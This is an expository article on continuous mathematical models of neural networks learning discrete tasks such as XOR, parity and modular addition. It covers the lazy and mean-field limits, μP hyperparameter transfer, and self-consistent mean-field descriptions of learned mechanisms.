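# Continuous mathematical models of discrete computation in neural networks

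## Discrete tasks and the approximations that make networks continuous

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training fits the weights to examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Each step of gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient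 descent uses only one example or a small batch at each step.

Neural networks do arithmetic on real numbers, but many of the tasks they learn are discrete. For example, a bracket in a computer program either has a partner or doesn't, and a sum is either right or wrong. Researchers still analyse such networks with differential equations and probability densities, often borrowed from physics. It is unclear how much of a network that has learned a discrete task these descriptions can capture.

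### Four discrete tasks

In a discrete task, the inputs and correct outputs come from finite sets, so a small change in the input can completely change the correct output. Four examples cover most of what follows.

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two bits plus a constant can compute it. For any such sum, the values at 00 and 11 add up to the same total as the values at 01 and 10, whereas XOR needs totals of 0 and 2. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

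ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Parity extends XOR to longer strings. The input has d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the k relevant bits are 1. The learner does not know which k bits are relevant. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. Flipping any one of the three relevant bits flips the answer, and on random inputs a learner that has found only two of them still guesses no better than chance. Checking all 19,600 triples against about twenty random examples is usually enough to rule out every wrong one. Gradient descent does not test a list of candidates this way, which is why parity is a hard test for it.

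Addition modulo p takes two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. For p = 113 the full table has 12,769 entries, and an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. If the network receives each number as a separate symbol, the input doesn't show that 5 is next to 6, and the network has to learn the circular order from the training examples.

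In the flip-flop task, named after an electronic memory circuit, symbols arrive one after another: "write 0", "write 1", "ignore" or "read". At each "read", the network must output the bit from the most recent write command. One bit of memory is enough for a sequence of any length, but the network must preserve that bit through any number of "ignore" symbols.

### What becomes continuous

A network's weights and outputs are already continuous, but it has a whole number of neurons, layers and training steps, and it reads a whole number of symbols. A continuum approximation replaces one of these counts with a continuous quantity. The approximation does not change the task. For example, XOR has four possible inputs however many neurons the network has.

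The most studied of these approximations lets the width of a hidden layer, its number of neurons N, go to infinity. The layer can then be described by the statistics of its whole population of neurons instead of a list of individual ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes a real parcel of gas.

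Training steps can become continuous too. If θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss, one step of gradient descent with step size η is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

Now measure time as t = kη and let η shrink to zero. The jumps merge into a smooth path that obeys the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

which goes by the name of gradient flow. This limit is independent of the one in width, although most early work took both together. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, took only the width to infinity and kept the steps discrete. They argued that continuous time is often an unnatural idealisation, because practitioners usually make the step size as large as they can to speed up training. How much real step sizes matter is a question for later, when the subject is sudden changes during training.

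Depth works similarly in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input. If each correction in an L-layer network shrinks like 1/L as L grows, the signal follows a smooth path through the network, with depth acting as time. If it shrinks like 1/√L, the signal diffuses randomly. The choice of scaling matters here too. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard versions of the infinite-width theory fail in deep networks because signals or gradients vanish.

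The fourth count is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. The model's attention layers form weighted averages over tokens, and with very many tokens such an average can approach an integral over a density. This matters for the flip-flop, whose answer depends on a single token, because that token has a weight of only 1/T in an equal average over T tokens.

### Two ways to scale a wide network

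Taking the width to infinity requires a decision about the size of the output, and that decision settles what kind of theory comes out. Consider a network with one hidden layer (a "two-layer" network, if one counts the output):

f(x) = s · Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N

Here wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. All the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a typical size that doesn't depend on N. The factor s keeps the sum from growing with N. The two standard choices are s = 1/√N and s = 1/N.

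Suppose that the network sees one example x with the correct answer y, and that the loss is ½(f(x) − y)². A gradient step then moves the input weights of neuron i by

Δwᵢ = −η (f(x) − y) · s · aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x

Apart from η and s, nothing on the right-hand side scales with N, so each neuron moves by about ηs. The output weight aᵢ moves by a similar amount. The output multiplies each neuron's contribution by s again, so each neuron's movement changes f(x) by about ηs². These N changes do not cancel, because each contains aᵢ twice, once from the movement and once from the output, and aᵢ² is positive. Together they change the output by about ηs²N. This product has to stay near 1 for training to make steady progress at every width.

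When a network multiplies the sum of its N neurons' outputs by s = 1/√N, a training step of constant size changes the network's output by an amount that doesn't depend on N, and each neuron moves by about 1/√N. With s = 1/N, a constant step size would change the output by only about 1/N. To keep the output change independent of N, the step size has to grow in proportion to N, and each neuron then moves by about 1.

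| | Output factor 1/√N | Output factor 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | constant | proportional to N |
| Output before training | random, about 1 | about 1/√N, vanishing |
| Output change in one step | about 1 | about 1 |
| Movement of one neuron | about 1/√N | about 1 |
| The same with N = 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

Yang and Hu give this argument for the hidden neurons' responses and extend it from one step to any number of steps that does not grow with the width. The network fits its data in both cases. With the factor 1/√N, it does so through a very large number of tiny adjustments, each of which improves the fit.

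The limit with 1/√N is the lazy regime. Because the neurons barely move, the slope of the output with respect to each weight barely changes either, and the network behaves like its own straight-line approximation around the starting weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the consequence. They defined the quantity

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ · ∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ, summed over all weights θⱼ

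which measures how strongly a training step on x′ shifts the output at x. In a network of finite width this "neural tangent kernel" is random at the start and drifts during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it is neither random nor drifting. Training then amounts to a kernel method, an older kind of learning algorithm that predicts by means of a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With a squared loss and gradient flow it even has an explicit solution: the error splits into components, and each of them decays as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ, which one can compute from the kernel before training begins.

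The word "lazy" comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which showed that the cause is the scale of a model's output rather than great width. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Simon and colleagues repeated one of the paper's demonstrations with a network of only 200 neurons, trained to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons. The loss fell with output multipliers of both 0.1 and 30. With 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, while with 30 they hardly moved and showed no trace of those directions.

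Geiger, Spigler and colleagues located the boundary by experiment in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019). They took networks with the factor 1/√N, applied an extra multiplier α, varied it over eleven orders of magnitude and trained the networks to sort images of clothes into two groups. The behaviour changed at α of about 1/√N, the multiplier that turns the first scaling into the second. Fully connected networks usually made fewer errors when lazy, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, did better when their neurons moved.

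The limit with 1/N, called the mean-field limit, allows feature learning, meaning that training changes how the hidden layers respond to inputs. Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of scalings for networks of any depth, every infinite-width limit in which training works at all either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes particular smooth activation functions and a training time that does not grow with width. There is still some dispute about what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in the lazy regime, and Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that the neurons' collective change is significant although each single change vanishes. This is a fair point about the output, but it does not mean that individual neurons respond differently after training.

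### The network as a distribution of neurons

With the factor 1/N, the output is an average over neurons, and an average depends only on how many neurons of each kind there are. One can therefore describe the network by a density ρₜ(a, w), the share of neurons that have weights near (a, w) at time t:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρₜ(a, w) da dw

Training moves the neurons about, and so changes the density. If θ now stands for the weights (a, w) of a single neuron, the density obeys, up to a factor that sets the speed,

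∂ρₜ/∂t = ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ), where Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρₜ(θ′) dθ′

The equation has the same form as those for a fluid or a gas. Neurons drift downhill on the landscape Ψ without jumping or disappearing. The term V is low where a neuron's response agrees with the correct answers. The term U is high where two neurons respond alike, so it pushes the population away from solutions in which every neuron responds the same way. Each neuron interacts with the population only through an averaged field, hence the physicists' term "mean field". The density is continuous even when the task is discrete, as with XOR, where V and U are averages over four equally likely inputs.

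Four groups arrived at this description independently in April and May 2018, with complementary results. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) derived the equation from stochastic gradient descent as N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, with bounds on the error. They also tested it on a network of 800 neurons trained to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. Histograms of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors at several moments in training closely matched the equation's solution.

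Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved a law of large numbers in which the density follows a deterministic path, even though the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. They trained networks on handwritten digits and found nearly identical weight distributions at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, calculated that a network of N neurons differs from the limit by about 1/√N, or roughly one per cent for 10,000 neurons. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed that any limit the density converges to has the lowest possible loss, provided the activation function meets certain conditions and the starting neurons are diverse enough. Their theorem doesn't specify how many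 neurons or how much training time this requires.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) showed in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* that, for a suitable size of the initial weights, the lazy regime is the early phase of the mean-field dynamics, before the neurons' weights have changed much.

### Trained networks, sampled networks and typical inputs

Everything so far concerns gradient descent, which starts from one random set of weights and follows one path. Some continuous theories describe something else, the Bayesian posterior. This is a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a random prior, for instance independent Gaussian weights, and favours weights that fit the data:

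P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · e^(−βL(θ))

The constant β sets how much a good fit counts. Sampling from the posterior means drawing a whole network at random according to these probabilities, rather than reaching it through a series of updates. The results can differ greatly from those of gradient descent. For parity, a set of weights that computes the right answer may have most of the posterior probability, yet gradient descent would take an impractically long time to reach it.

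Noisy gradient descent connects training to Bayesian inference. Mei and colleagues also studied this method, which adds a random kick and a slight shrinkage of the weights to every step. The equation for the density then gains a diffusion term, like that for dye spreading in water, and the density settles where low loss and high disorder balance. If run for long enough, this kind of training samples from a posterior. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and opinions differ on how much that matters. In the discussion below the essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one commenter expected posterior probabilities to govern the statistics of ordinary training to a significant degree, while another insisted that the two processes are meaningfully different. Whether a Bayesian reading fits also depends on scaling. With the factor 1/√N, an infinitely wide random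 network is a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of random functions. In the feature-learning limits that Yang and Hu classify, the network's function at infinite width is not random, and they conclude that those limits do not fit a Bayesian reading. A posterior calculation that shows feature learning has to scale its prior differently or keep the width finite, and its results do not carry over to gradient descent without further argument.

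Continuous theories also differ from much of computer science in making average-case statements, which concern typical inputs or networks, rather than worst-case statements, which hold for every one. Simon and colleagues explicitly hope for a theory that prioritizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. The mean-field equation is average-case by construction, because the data enter it only through the averages V and U. In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues list typical behaviour among the features that the equation highlights, and local minima and statistical noise among those it neglects.

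For a smooth task the difference may be slight, since an input close to a typical one has nearly the same answer. This need not hold for a discrete task. A network that gets one entry wrong in the addition table modulo 113 is more than 99.99 per cent accurate, but it has not learned addition modulo 113. Across all 50-bit strings, an error rate of one in a billion gives about a million wrong answers.

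### Three possible predictions

A continuous model might first of all predict whether a network with a given width, scaling and number of training examples learns a discrete task, meaning that it answers correctly on inputs outside the training set. This question is well defined for both gradient descent and the posterior, but the answers may differ.

Gradient flow might also predict when a network learns the right solution, because time t in the flow corresponds to t/η steps of actual training, where η is the learning rate. In the lazy regime, the decay rates λ determine the whole timetable in advance. A posterior doesn't include training time, so it can only predict how many examples it takes before the right solution dominates.

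Lastly, it might predict the mechanism, the internal steps by which the trained network turns its input into its output. This asks for more than the right answers, as XOR already shows. The two-neuron formula given earlier adds the bits and then corrects for the case in which both are 1. Another pair of neurons computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and uses one neuron for each of the two inputs whose answer is 1. The formulas agree on all four inputs, so no test on valid inputs can tell them apart. They place their neurons at different weights, however, and a density ρₜ can register that. At the point (½, ½), which the task never presents, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

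## The view that finite networks approximate an infinite one

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious case for continuous models. They expect a physics of deep learning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to be a single mathematical theory, derived from first principles, that describes the training process, the hidden layers' responses, the final weights and the network's performance but leaves out most of the detail.

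The group focuses on aggregate quantities partly because a large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and it considers a theory that tracks each one all but hopeless. The regularities that researchers have found so far also mostly concern totals and averages. The best known is the scaling law, which says that within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of weights. The group admits that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law either, and that finding those that do takes skill. It prefers average-case predictions for a similar reason. Classical learning theory offered guarantees for simple models, but deep networks train and generalise better than those guarantees can explain.

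Simon and colleagues also argue that learning mechanics could be useful for AI safety. Governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory might identify the variables worth describing. It might also help mechanistic interpretability, which studies trained networks to find their mechanisms. Researchers there often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's responses, or that a given mechanism is active on only a few inputs. Learning mechanics could explain when training produces networks like that, and why a mechanism forms at all. These benefits are still only hoped for, and the group accepts that its theory is too low-level to explain what a network's features mean.

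### The Discretization Hypothesis

Using infinite limits makes sense only if real networks resemble them. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are "noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size". They compare it to solving a differential equation on a grid. To calculate how heat spreads along a metal rod, a computer stores the temperature at a finite number of points and advances it in small time steps. The grid is not part of the physics, and a finer one takes more computation but brings the answer closer to the true solution. In a neural network, width and depth would correspond to the grid, and perhaps the learning rate (the step size η), the batch size and the amount of data would too. If the error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the width, as in the mean-field limit, making a network four times as wide halves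 the error.

In testable form, the hypothesis is that finite-size corrections "typically worsen performance" while saving data, time, memory and computation. Falsifying it would require showing that finite size brings "a general benefit that cannot be achieved any other way". Large training steps, for example, sometimes lead to networks that generalise better, but this doesn't falsify the hypothesis because the benefit doesn't depend on the steps being large. A gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely follows the path of large-step training.

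The hypothesis has some direct evidence. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained four-layer versions of the language model GPT-3 at widths from 256 to 32,768, with the same settings throughout. Wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training, except for one brief period, although the test used only one random start per width. This pattern depends on how the network is scaled, and wider networks sometimes did worse under the standard scaling.

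Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. Because it is worded with "typically" and "general", no single counterexample would refute it. If a narrow network learned parity from fewer examples than a wide one, that would count as an exception. It is also unclear which infinite network a finite one approximates. When width and data grow together, the result can depend on the ratio between them. If width alone goes to infinity, the network can fit its whole training set, and the theory no longer reproduces the scaling laws.

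### How to scale a deep network

The programme's best practical evidence is a recipe called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Yang and Hu derived it by extending the 1/N scaling of two-layer networks to networks of any depth. It requires that a training step change every layer's responses by an amount that doesn't depend on width. For a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of width N, trained by stochastic gradient descent, the rules are:

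| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/d | 1/d | η | ηN |
| First to second hidden layer | 1/N | 1/N | η | η |
| Second hidden layer to output | 1/N | 1/N² | η | η/N |

Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the three μP rates become η, η/N and η/N.

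The powers of N already appear in a network with one hidden layer, no activation function and a single number x as input:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_N v_N) x

In the standard scaling, each input weight uᵢ starts at a size of about 1 and each output weight vᵢ at about 1/√N. One step with learning rate 1 adds θuᵢ to vᵢ and θvᵢ to uᵢ, where θ depends on the error and on x but does not grow with N. The output becomes

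f(x) = (Σuᵢvᵢ + θ Σuᵢ² + θ Σvᵢ² + θ² Σuᵢvᵢ) x

The sum Σuᵢ² is about N, so with 10,000 neurons the output jumps to about 10,000θx. Dividing the learning rate by N prevents this, but each input weight then moves by only about θ/N^1.5, or a millionth of θ at this width. The limit is lazy because the input layer has practically stopped learning.

In μP the output weights start at about 1/N, and the learning rates are N for the input weights and 1/N for the output weights. The two middle terms become (θ/N) Σuᵢ² and θN Σvᵢ². Both terms are about θ at any width, and each input weight also moves by about θ.

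If every such term has a limit, so does the whole curve of final loss against η, and its lowest point converges too. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a sum of n random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a constant c. If the ideal result has a standard deviation of 2, the best c is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. But if one writes c = α/√n, the best α is 2 in both cases, so one can find it on the small sum and reuse it on the large one.

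### What the transfer experiments showed

The first tests in *Tensor Programs V* used small networks that sort photographs into ten classes. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 with the standard scaling, but hardly changed with μP.

The group then chose settings for large language models by experimenting only on small ones. For BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The resulting model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned earlier version. When they copied the settings without μP, training diverged.

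For a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, they searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller, using 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The large model trained with these settings had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The paper reports that the rerun mistakenly used a different method of representing word order and that the μP model used more precise arithmetic, so the improvement may not come entirely from better settings.

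Transfer does not work well for settings that control overfitting, and for language models it needs a minimum width of around 256. Within those limits, it seems to have caught on. Jamie Simon, a research fellow at Imbue, said in an interview with the company that developers used μP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling up.

### Why a small network is wide enough

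Transfer is useful because the best learning rate settles at widths where the loss is still improving. The existence of a limit does not explain why the learning rate settles first. If the small network were close enough to the limit to compute the same function as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* left the reason as an open question.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate does settle, in deep networks without activation functions. After any fixed number of steps, the output of such a network is a polynomial in η. Under μP its coefficients converge as the width grows, and so does the best η, to a value above zero. For a single training step on one example x, with L trained layers, the limit is

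η = d / (L‖x‖²)

For an input with ‖x‖² = d and four trained layers, the best learning rate is thus 1/4 at any large width. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate after one step goes to zero as width grows. The theorem assumes fixed input and output layers and gradient descent on the full dataset. It also covers only networks without activation functions, which is a more serious restriction for discrete tasks because such networks only compute weighted sums of their inputs and cannot learn even XOR. In Hayou's experiments, networks with ReLU neurons behaved similarly, but the proof does not extend to them.

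Convergence may be too slow to make hyperparameter transfer useful. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares two gaps at width N: the distance a of the best achievable loss from its limit, and the distance b of the best setting from its own limit. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so a borrowed setting that is off by b raises the loss by about b². Transfer beats direct tuning if b² shrinks faster than a. In one solvable model, which trains only the output weights, both gaps fall at least as fast as 1/N. At the 1/N rate, a hundredfold increase in width reduces the loss gap by a factor of 100 and the extra loss from a borrowed setting by a factor of 10,000.

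They also found a task on which μP gives no such advantage. A two-layer ReLU network had to classify random points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a sphere, and b² shrank no faster than a. They suspect this is because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of neurons to do the task well. Some discrete tasks may also need more neurons than any practical network has, so μP may give no such advantage on them either.

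For language models, Ghosh and colleagues split each weight update into separate directions and ranked these by their effect on the loss. In small models with widths from 128 to 2,048, the top 60 directions in each layer produced most of the improvement, and nearly the same improvement at every width. The other directions accounted for the benefit of extra width but had little influence on which learning rate was best. This would explain why the best learning rate can stay the same as models widen, even though wider models perform better, but Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative. The pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over many directions, and a learning rate tuned at width 128 was then no longer the best for wide models. In networks that classify photographs, the best learning rate barely changed with width for the easiest quarter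 of the images, but it drifted as width grew for the hardest 5 per cent.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) questions whether the theory behind μP explains its success at all. The derivation assumes a fixed number of training steps and a fixed dataset while the width grows, but real training runs have many more steps than neurons in a layer, and larger models usually get more data. The paper identifies four differences between μP and a standard scaling whose learning rate already shrinks like 1/N, and tests all 16 combinations on language models trained with a variant of Adam. Almost the entire advantage came from the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and which μP trains at a rate that doesn't shrink with width. *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that a lower overall rate would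 leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained, so this result partly supports the theory. But the other three changes, which the theory also prescribes, contributed little. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies the case where training gets longer as networks get wider, and notes that theoretical understanding of it is still limited.

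Success with language models would not guarantee success with XOR or modular addition. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this limitation for the sake of a simple picture of large models. Many discrete tasks are both small and handcrafted. However, the group still counts modular arithmetic among the settings where theorists have begun to solve nonlinear networks.

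### Could simpler arguments have given the same rule?

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed the case for learning mechanics in *Quick Paper Review* and found few practical results. Chan accepted μP as the exception, but noted that researchers can also derive such scaling rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers had told Chan that academic theory of this kind did not help them with large language models. This seems inconsistent with Simon's account of how widely developers have used μP, and neither Chan nor Simon gives enough detail to settle the matter.

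Chan is right that one training step in a linear network is enough to find the powers of N in the rule. The infinite-width theory adds that, in the broad family of scalings Yang and Hu classified, only μP keeps every layer learning at full speed. A toy model can't establish that. Experiments can find a good scaling without any theory, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that this requires searches that take a lot of compute, and that the fitted curve may fail outside the range of the data. But the theory does not predict how quickly the best learning rate settles as width grows, which practitioners need to know before they can trust a small model. The case for using μP at realistic widths therefore rests mainly on experiments.

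Chan partly retracted the criticism a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant individual, Greg Yang, but found on further reading that it drew on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals travel through deep random networks before training, and that it extended the mean-field theory of two-layer networks. Chan now credited this tradition with cumulative progress and with falsifiable predictions that had held up in practice.

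The concession does not extend to the inner workings of trained networks. In the original review, Chan saw no hope of using learning mechanics to audit a particular network, and the retraction does not cover that objection. Chan also still thought it far from established that any theory could explain why heavily overparameterised networks generalise, or could predict which features they learn.

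## The view that mean-field equations can reveal learned mechanisms

Dmitry Vaintrob, Lauren Greenspan and their colleagues also study infinitely wide networks, but for the simple, idealised mechanisms they yield rather than as approximations of real networks. Finite networks may learn some of these mechanisms too. Vaintrob thinks that practical networks are not close to the infinite-width limit and that many new phenomena appear at realistic widths. The group works at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that in July 2026 announced PIRAMID, a division that uses statistical physics to build a scientific basis for mechanistic interpretability. Vaintrob leads its learning theory team.

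Vaintrob and Greenspan argue in *Mean field sequence* that every interpretation of a network relies on an idealisation, a simpler model that the interpreter believes explains the real network's behaviour well. Interpretability therefore needs "an encyclopedia (or recipe book) of idealizations". Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a layer's responses into many rarely active features, take their idealisation from compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics. Mean-field theory could supply others. The group's main example is modular addition, where it says the theory yields the mechanism researchers first found by taking a trained network apart. A later section examines that result.

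On this view, the lazy and mean-field regimes exist only at infinite width, so it makes no sense to ask which one a real network is in. One can still ask which one a particular task or mechanism resembles. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that recognising handwritten digits looks roughly like the lazy limit, and modular addition like the mean-field limit. This claim is more modest than the Discretization Hypothesis, and someone still has to check whether each mechanism survives at finite width.

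### A loop between the network and its neurons

Vaintrob and Greenspan compare a neuron to a bakery. The bakery depends on the economy, but the economy hardly changes if one bakery closes. Yet the economy is nothing more than the bakeries and all the other businesses together. In a wide network, the economy's place belongs to the background, which is the combined effect of all the neurons. Let F(b) be the distribution of neurons that a background b produces, and G(ρ) the background that a distribution ρ of neurons produces. Then b has to satisfy

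b = G(F(b))

In other words, b is a fixed point, a value that the two steps together leave unchanged. Physicists call such a solution self-consistent.

For a two-layer network with the output factor 1/N, the background is simply the network's output f(x). Suppose that the weights follow a Bayesian posterior, proportional to the prior times e^(−βL), where the loss L is the average of (f(x) − y(x))² over the training inputs. One neuron changes f by about 1/N, and so changes the loss by about 1/N. If the data are to influence single neurons at every width, β has to grow in proportion to N. With β = cN/2, the two steps of the loop become

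ρ(a, w) ∝ ρ₀(a, w) · exp(c · ⟨(y(x) − f(x)) · a σ(w·x)⟩)

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw

Here ρ₀ is the prior for one neuron, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the training inputs. The first equation makes a neuron more probable if its response agrees with the network's remaining error. The second adds up the neurons to give the output. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) gives the general version for deeper networks, where the background of each hidden layer also includes a kernel, which records how similarly the layer's neurons respond to any two inputs.

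We can calculate this loop for a network with one training example. Let the input and the correct answer both be 1, let c = 1.5, and leave out the activation function, so that each neuron contributes the product aw. Under the prior, a and w are independent standard normal variables. If the network's output is f, the data act on each neuron with strength h = 1.5(1 − f). Under the first equation, a and w are then correlated, and their product averages h/(1 − h²) for h between −1 and 1.

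| Assumed output f | Pull h | Average of aw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The only self-consistent value is f = 2/3. At that value, the correlation between a and w is ½, up from 0 under the prior, so the neurons have changed in response to the data.

This example has one solution, but mean-field equations can have several. Vaintrob and Hänni describe the infinite-width limit as a mixture of self-consistent solutions, and the neurons are independent only within one of them. If two different mechanisms for the same task each gave a solution with equal weight in the mixture, examining a few neurons could reveal which mechanism the others implement.

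Vaintrob and Greenspan acknowledge that the step from the background to the neurons is the riskier half of the loop. It can fail when local patterns matter. Their example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each interact only with their nearest neighbours. The step works better when each part interacts with a great many others, as neurons do in a fully connected layer.

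This version of the loop describes a posterior, not a training run. Vaintrob and Greenspan reply that a related theory, dynamical mean-field theory, covers gradient descent, and that in experiments, Bayesian sampling often finds structures similar to those gradient descent finds. They also say the theory extends to any number of layers but works best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms within deep ones.

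### Training neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the loop on a wide two-layer network with two input numbers and a bounded, S-shaped activation function. They trained it on unlimited data to compute a fixed function of the inputs. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. After training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape. In the lazy limit, they would have kept the Gaussian distribution of their random starting values.

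Vaintrob and Greenspan then used the trained network as a fixed background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently and from its own random start. Plotted together, these neurons formed the same clover-leaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. But when they used a background from a model that behaved more like a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not match it.

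The experiment suggests that a trained network can satisfy the self-consistency condition, though the post only compares plots and gives no numerical values for the two losses. It does not show that the equations could have predicted the clover-leaf, because the background came from a network that had already learned it. A two-layer network is also the easiest case, because in deeper networks the backgrounds of different layers depend on each other.

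One reader, commenting on *Mean field sequence*, took each single neuron's target to be the difference between the correct answer and the trained network's output, and was surprised that neurons learning what the network has missed would add up to the network itself. The one-example network above suggests an explanation. At its fixed point, the remaining error is 1/3 but the neurons average 2/3, because the error sets how strongly each neuron is pulled rather than the value the neurons produce together.

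### How independent neurons can cooperate

Vaintrob argues that neurons can work together on something complicated even if they are independent of each other given the background, and often meets the objection that they cannot. Vaintrob's answer is a simplified picture in which each neuron in a layer has one of a limited number of jobs, and the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers depends only on their jobs. The number of jobs stays finite even if there are infinitely many neurons. The complexity of the mechanism lies in the jobs and the connections between them.

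A Boolean circuit, which is a network of logic gates, shows how this works. Let clip(z) be an activation function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0 and turns numbers above 1 into 1. For two bits,

OR = clip(x₁ + x₂)

AND = clip(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

XOR = clip(OR − AND)

Now suppose that a network has to compute the XOR of x₁ and x₂ and, separately, the XOR of x₃ and x₄, as a first step towards the parity of all four bits. Its first hidden layer needs four jobs, an OR and an AND for each pair. The second needs two, one for each XOR. If both layers have 1,000 neurons and each job in the first layer has 250, these weights between the layers will do:

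| From a neuron whose job is | To a neuron for XOR of x₁, x₂ | To a neuron for XOR of x₃, x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| OR of x₁, x₂ | 0.004 | 0 |
| AND of x₁, x₂ | −0.004 | 0 |
| OR of x₃, x₄ | 0 | 0.004 |
| AND of x₃, x₄ | 0 | −0.004 |

The 250 OR neurons for the first pair together contribute 250 × 0.004 = 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the matching AND neurons contribute −1 when both are. Eight numbers therefore describe a million weights. The table also shows how the gates are connected, because each XOR job takes input from only two gates.

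No neuron in the first layer computes XOR, so the network has to combine several of them. They are still independent in the sense that the theory requires, because each neuron's job could be chosen at random, with equal chances, regardless of the others' jobs. Each job would then get about 250 neurons, give or take 14, and the signal from each gate would be off by about 5 per cent. With 100,000 neurons, and proportionally smaller weights, the error would be about half a per cent. In a comment on *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob estimates more generally that if a suitable distribution of neurons exists, N neurons drawn from it reproduce the output to within about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs. The hard part is to prove that such a distribution exists. The estimate also allows larger errors on a few inputs, which matters for a discrete task.

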